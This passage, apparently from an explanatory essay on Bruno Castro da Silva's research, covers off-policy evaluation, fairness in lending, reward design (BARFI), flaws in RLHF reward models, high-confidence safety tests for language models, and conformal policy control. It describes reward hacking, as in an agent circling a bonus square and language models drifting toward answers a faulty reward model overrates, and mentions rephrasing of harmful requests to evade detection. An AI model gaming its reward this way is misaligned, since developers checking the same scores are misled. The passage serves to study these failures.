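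Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, had already found a way to detect this. Da Silva was one of the six researchers, and da Silva's publication list records a best paper award for the work at a reinforcement learning conference in 2022. Their method, UnO, estimates the whole distribution of outcomes under a new policy. For any value ν, it estimates the probability of a return of ν or less as

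F̂(ν) = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ 1{Gᵢ ≤ ν},

where Gᵢ is the return in the i-th record, ρᵢ is its importance weight and the last term is 1 if the return is no higher than ν and 0 otherwise. In the loan example, one tenth of the records show −10 and each has a weight of 1.6, which gives 16 per cent.

A user can read off the median, the variance or the average among the worst-off 5 per cent from this curve. To get guarantees, UnO computes confidence intervals at several points on the curve and joins them into a band. A cumulative probability never falls as ν rises, so these intervals also limit the curve between the chosen points. The program then looks for the worst curve that fits inside the band. Because all the bounds come from the same band, they hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The bounds on the average were about as tight as those from a specialised method, and for the variance UnO often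 needed only a tenth of the data. Measures that depend on rare outcomes needed the most data. The ELF paper suggests combining the two methods, which would let a bank set a limit on harm to its worst-off applicants.

UnO can also account for sudden or gradual change. For a sudden change, such as using a treatment on a different population, the user specifies ε, the most that any point on the curve might move, and UnO widens the band by ε on each side. With an ε of 0.05, an upper bound of 18 per cent on the share of people harmed becomes 23 per cent. This covers more kinds of change than Shifty does, but the user can't estimate ε from the old data. For gradual change, UnO fits a trend to the past curves and extends it. In a simulated recommendation system where users' interests drifted over 1,000 rounds, bounds that ignored the drift missed the true distribution. Bounds that followed the trend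 were more accurate but wider, and their coverage is only approximate.

All of this still depends on importance sampling, which becomes much less precise when a policy makes many decisions in a row. The weights multiply, so ten decisions with a weight of 1.6 each give a combined weight of 110. ELF avoids this by treating each person as a single decision.

### When the decisions themselves change the world

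Extending a past trend works if the change comes from outside, but it can mislead badly when the policy is causing the change. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023), which da Silva co-authored and which was presented at NeurIPS in 2022, gives the example of a robot that does one job a day. It earns 8 if it walks and 10 if it runs, but running wears out its motors and slightly lowers what it can earn by either method from then on. If each day of running reduces later earnings by 1 per cent, a robot that always runs earns about 634 over 100 days, compared with 800 for one that always walks. Running still earns more on any single day, so an algorithm that attributes the wear to outside causes will choose to run every day and make the damage worse. Da Silva's early work on context detection would not have predicted the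 wear either, because it switches between models once the surroundings have changed.

The method in the 2022 paper, OPEN, assumes that the world may change but that the way it changes stays fixed. More exactly, if someone knows how well a policy performs today and which policy the robot follows today, that is enough to predict how well the first policy will perform tomorrow, apart from chance. OPEN works in three steps:

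1. It uses importance sampling to estimate how the new policy would have performed on each past day.
2. It applies a second set of weights to correct for the damage that the old policy did between one day and the next.
3. It fits a model that predicts each day's performance from the day before, and runs that model forward.

The second step is the new idea. If the robot mostly ran while collecting the data, its walking performance fell quickly too, and a simple trend would predict the same decline for a robot that always walks. So OPEN has to learn from the days that followed a walk, which can leave very little data. If the old policy chose walking at random on one day in five, the robot walked on both days in only 4 per cent of consecutive pairs, and each of those pairs gets a weight of 25.

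The third step has to correct for this noise, because noise in a regression's input makes the fitted relationship too weak, even with unlimited data. OPEN therefore first predicts each day's performance from the previous day's estimate, then uses this smoother prediction as the input. Economists call the previous day's estimate an instrumental variable. It works because it is related to the true performance but uncorrelated with the noise in the current estimate.

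Chandak and colleagues compared OPEN with a method that ignores change and one that assumes all change comes from outside. They tested the methods on the toy robot, a car whose engine wears out, a diabetes simulator and a simulation of air ambulances. OPEN generally gave the least biased predictions, including for the diabetes patients, whose bodies changed regardless of treatment. Its estimates could still be very noisy when the world changed quickly. Unlike UnO, OPEN gives no confidence bound with its estimate. Chandak and colleagues proved only that its model of the change becomes correct as data accumulate, and only if the relationship is linear. A Seldonian safety test needs an upper bound that holds for a limited amount of data, so OPEN could help a user spot a harmful policy but could not certify that a policy was safe.

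In their 2026 paper, Valdrighi and colleagues return to lending and ask whether a lender must give up profit to help a disadvantaged group once its loans have changed the applicants. In their simple model, each applicant has one score, which loans and refusals change in known ways. A lender that earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default breaks even on average when an applicant has an 80 per cent chance of repaying. If applicants at that point in the disadvantaged group later become better customers than they would have been after a refusal, the lender gains by approving a few more of them. The researchers proved that, in this case, a lender that gives fairness too little weight does worse by its own standards than one that gives it more. This holds for rules that never lower any group's approval rate. If the rule also turns away members of the better-off group, the gain from the disadvantaged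 group has to outweigh the loss from the better-off group.

A lender can gain without applicants being better off. If it counts only its mistakes, its results can also improve when applicants' scores fall so far that it can easily tell who won't repay. ELF would block a rule with that effect only if the user had chosen applicants' finances as the impact to protect.

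## Misleading rewards, language models and his public views, 2023 to 2026

A constraint covers only what the user thought to measure, and rewards have a similar weakness. A robot that earns nothing until it reaches its goal may learn very slowly, so designers often add auxiliary rewards for steps that seem to lead towards the goal. If the designer misjudges those steps, the robot may learn to collect the auxiliary rewards and never reach the goal. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that learns how much to rely on auxiliary rewards. Castro da Silva was the last author, and his homepage lists the paper as a NeurIPS spotlight, among the top 3 per cent of submissions. He had already published on automatic reward design with Ricardo Grunitzki and Bazzan in 2017 and 2018.

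### An agent that circles a bonus square

In the simplest example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and earns 100 for reaching the top right corner, which ends the episode. The designer adds a bonus of 50 for entering the centre square, because it lies on the way. An agent that crosses the centre once and then finishes collects 150. If it instead keeps stepping on and off the centre, it collects 50 every second step, so by its fourth visit it has 200 and little reason to finish.

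The usual remedy is potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed in 1999. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), and the agent receives an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. With γ close to 1, stepping onto the centre square adds about 50 to the reward and stepping off subtracts 50, so circling gains nothing. Ng and his co-authors proved that a policy that is best under the shaped reward is also best under the original one.

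But shaping may not help the agent learn. Many programs use policy gradients, improving a policy by small steps in the direction that seems to raise its return. Gupta and colleagues proved that shaping leaves the average step unchanged and can make individual steps noisier. The scores must also depend only on the state, so a designer can't use them to recommend an action.

### How BARFI adjusts the reward

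The researchers' method, BARFI, trains the agent on a blend of rewards:

r(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × original reward + φ₃(s) × auxiliary reward.

Here φ₁ is a bonus that the program learns, and φ₂ and φ₃ are weights that can differ from state to state. An inner loop trains a policy to maximise the blended reward. An outer loop scores that policy by the original reward alone and adjusts the blend to raise the score. In the grid, BARFI learned a penalty for entering the centre square that cancelled the designer's bonus.

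The outer loop needs to know how a change in the blend would alter the policy that the inner loop settles on. Retraining the policy for every possible change would take far too long. BARFI instead uses the fact that once training has settled, the next update to the policy is zero. If the blend φ changes slightly, the policy θ has to move just far enough to bring the update back to zero:

dθ/dφ = −H⁻¹A,

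where A is the effect of the blend on the update and H is the effect of the policy on it. With a single parameter each, suppose A is 2 and H is −4. Raising φ by 0.1 then raises θ by 0.05. If a higher θ lowers the original return, the outer loop reduces φ. Real policies have many parameters, which makes H a very large matrix, so the program approximates its inverse without ever storing it.

Ignoring every hint could also produce a good policy, but slowly. The outer loop therefore also learns the inner loop's discount factor, with a small penalty for high values. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of 100 that is ten steps away is worth only about 0.1 now. The blended reward then has to favour the right action almost immediately to train a good policy.

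### Good and misleading hints

CartPole is a standard test in which a program moves a cart to keep a pole balanced, with a top score of 500. The researchers first tuned a controller that solved it. The good hint gave the program 5 for each action that matched the controller's and subtracted 1 for each that did not. The misleading hint reversed those signs.

| Method | Score with good hint | Score with misleading hint |
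|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 |
| Adding the hint to the reward | 498.9 | 9.04 |
| Potential-based shaping | 8.98 | 500 |

Simply adding the misleading hint to the reward failed because each correct action lost the program 5 points and each step of balancing earned it only 1, so it scored higher by dropping the pole.

Shaping gave the opposite result because these hints depend on actions. The researchers had to extend the formula to cover them, so the agent received γ times the hint for its next action minus the hint for its current one. Over an episode nearly all these terms cancel, leaving each action with its ordinary future reward minus its own hint. Under the good hint, a correct action therefore lost 5 and a wrong one gained 1. Shaping scored perfectly with the misleading hint only because it reversed that hint too.

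This was a harsh test of shaping, since the 1999 proof does not cover hints about actions. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it earns 1 at the top. This test was fairer because one hint rewarded speed, which depends only on the state. Shaping still scored 0, compared with 0.63 for simple addition and 0.90 for BARFI. In a third task, a simulated robot earned rewards for running forward and received a small penalty for effort. Every method tested learned to run with the usual penalty, but only the two versions of BARFI did when the researchers quadrupled it.

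BARFI was thus the only method that did well throughout, though it scored slightly lower than simple addition when the CartPole hint was good. But it treats the original reward as correct. Suppose a company rewards a delivery robot for speed and adds a penalty for collisions as the auxiliary reward. If avoiding collisions slows the robot down, BARFI may remove the penalty. To prevent this, the designer would have to include collisions in the original reward or in a separate constraint.

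BARFI also gives no high-confidence guarantee. Its outer loop uses an estimate of average return, with no safety test and no option to return NSF. During an initial warm-up period, the agent adds the two rewards together, so a misleading hint has its full effect. That is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real robot. BARFI could supply the candidate for a Seldonian safety test but could not replace the test.

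### When the reward itself comes from people's judgements

Language models usually have no original reward to fall back on, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. Developers therefore turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) examined the method as of April 2024. Da Silva is the last of its eight authors, who came from UMass, Princeton and elsewhere.

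In the usual version of RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score R, to predict those choices:

Pr(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores.

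The paper's main criticism is that people can judge only a tiny share of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, or pieces of text, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible sequences of ten tokens. Many different reward models can fit the same human judgements perfectly but score other answers differently. A language model trained to maximise the score can drift towards answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly. Developers may not notice, because the score they are checking comes from the same faulty reward model.

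Even if a reward model fits the human judgements perfectly, that does not guarantee that it will score other answers correctly. These numbers do not measure how often reward models fail, because every neural network is trained on a tiny share of its possible inputs and many still work well on new ones. Chaudhari and colleagues supported their case by reviewing earlier research.

They made two further criticisms. People usually judge a complete answer, so the model gets one score at the end and little information about which parts were good or bad. Reward models average over people who disagree. If half the judges would give a blunt answer 10 and the other half 0, the reward model gives it 5, a score no judge would give. Chaudhari and colleagues suggested predicting a range of scores instead, and called for safety measures when people use models trained this way.

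### A safety test for language models

*Seldonian Toolkit* (2023), by Hoag, Kostas, da Silva and two others, presents a software package that lets engineers build Seldonian algorithms into their own systems. Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* page lists regression, classification and reinforcement learning among its uses. In a tutorial on predicting credit risk with quasi-Seldonian algorithms, Seldonian ML warns that the fairness definitions are only examples and may be wrong for real lending.

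*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to language models. Da Silva is not an author, but three of its authors, Metevier, Hoag and Thomas, had worked with him. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF. Both methods train a reward model on judgements of which answer is more helpful and a separate cost model on judgements of which is more harmful. They then maximise the reward while trying to keep the average cost below a limit.

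HC-RLHF adds candidate selection, which includes a margin for uncertainty in the model's average cost during training, and a safety test, which then checks the average cost on held-out prompts. If the model fails, the developer can go back to the earlier one.

The researchers worked with three small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest, with 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.1. Every candidate model passed the safety test and stayed within the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be about 4 per cent, so this is fair evidence that the rate is lower. But because no candidate was unsafe, the experiment provides little evidence of how well the test would catch a bad model.

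In a second experiment, the researchers tried five limits on a 3-billion-parameter model, with 4,000 prompts for the safety test. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest, but they ran the experiment only once for each limit. They also had GPT-4 compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and more harmless in 46 and less harmless in 29.

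The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, and a cost model can be wrong about new answers in the same ways as a reward model. The cost model's zero point is also arbitrary, because it is trained only on comparisons, and adding 10 to every cost would fit them equally well. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push harmful answers towards high costs and harmless ones towards low costs, but Chittepu and colleagues left them out. A limit of zero therefore doesn't necessarily separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

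As with delayed impact, a limit on average harm can still allow rare, serious harm. Limiting that would require a constraint on how often harm exceeds some level. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that users send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test. They acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which would weaken the guarantee.

### Certifying a model or restraining it

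*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a way to use part of what a new model has learned even if the model would fail a safety test. It starts from an old policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and limits how much more likely any action can become. The restrained policy gives each action a probability proportional to

min(new probability, β × old probability).

Suppose a medical chatbot can give a cautious answer, which never does harm, or a bold one, which does harm 20 per cent of the time. The old policy gives the bold answer 10 per cent of the time and the new one 80 per cent, so their harm rates are 2 and 16 per cent. With β = 2, the formula gives 0.2 for each answer, so the restrained policy chooses each answer half of the time and has a harm rate of 10 per cent. If the user will accept a harm rate of at most 10 per cent, 2 is the highest β allowed.

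In practice nobody knows these harm rates, so the method estimates them from the old policy's records by importance sampling. It starts with a very small β, which keeps behavior close to the old policy's, and raises β until the estimated risk plus a margin would exceed the limit. The developer does not need to retrain the new model, but must be able to calculate how likely each policy is to take a given action.

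A Seldonian algorithm limits the probability of returning a policy that breaks the constraint, while conformal policy control limits the average harm across all the policies it might produce from different sets of data. That average can exceed the chosen limit by a small term that depends on how sensitive β is to a single record. If half of all runs produced a policy with a 4 per cent harm rate and the other half one with 16 per cent, the average would meet a limit of 10 per cent, but the runs would violate a Seldonian guarantee with the same limit and δ = 0.05.

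A Seldonian guarantee can also allow more harm on average. With δ = 0.05, one run in 20 could return a policy that always does harm, while the rest return policies exactly at the 10 per cent limit. The average rate of harm would then be 14.5 per cent. *Conformal Policy Control* therefore presents neither guarantee as stronger in every case. A hospital choosing one policy for all its patients has good reason to prefer the Seldonian guarantee, because it will use the policy from a single run.

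High-probability guarantees can reduce performance more. The paper tested a related method that removes doubtful claims from a chatbot's medical answers. It kept more of the true claims than a rival method with a high-probability guarantee, which was more cautious than necessary. The exact calculation for policy control itself is too slow, so the experiments used approximations that the proof does not cover.

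### What da Silva has said in public

Da Silva made his clearest public statements about the effects of AI in *Pioneering AI Research to Address Complex Challenges in Society*, a UMass Amherst article from March 2025, the month Barto and Sutton received the Turing Award. He predicted that companies would find reinforcement learning very profitable and use it to "make any type of decision now made by humans". He also expected small, adaptable robots to take on many more tasks in businesses and homes.

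He thought robots would gradually replace employees in many jobs, "with huge implications for society". Companies would save money and many people would probably lose their jobs, but new types of work would also appear. He gave no dates or figures, and did not say whether the new jobs would make up for the lost ones. His own research aims at robots that work with little human intervention, so if it succeeds, it will probably add to these changes.

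Da Silva said students need to understand the theory and think about why methods work, so that they can find gaps in the research and challenge its assumptions. He wanted them to look for new approaches to AI as well as small improvements. He was also surprised that people had taken so long to see that reinforcement learning was more than an academic curiosity.

Some of his colleagues have said more than he has about the dangers of AI. Scott Niekum, also at UMass and a co-author of the work on demographic shift, signed the 2023 statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The UMass Amherst article attributes that position to Niekum, not to da Silva. Thomas, who runs the website about Seldonian algorithms, states there that co-authors may not share its views.

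Da Silva appears to have made no public statement, in English or Portuguese, on catastrophic risk from AI or on how governments should regulate AI. His homepage lists AI safety among his interests but does not discuss either subject. The BARFI paper acknowledges a gift from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, but accepting research money does not show that he shares the funder's views.
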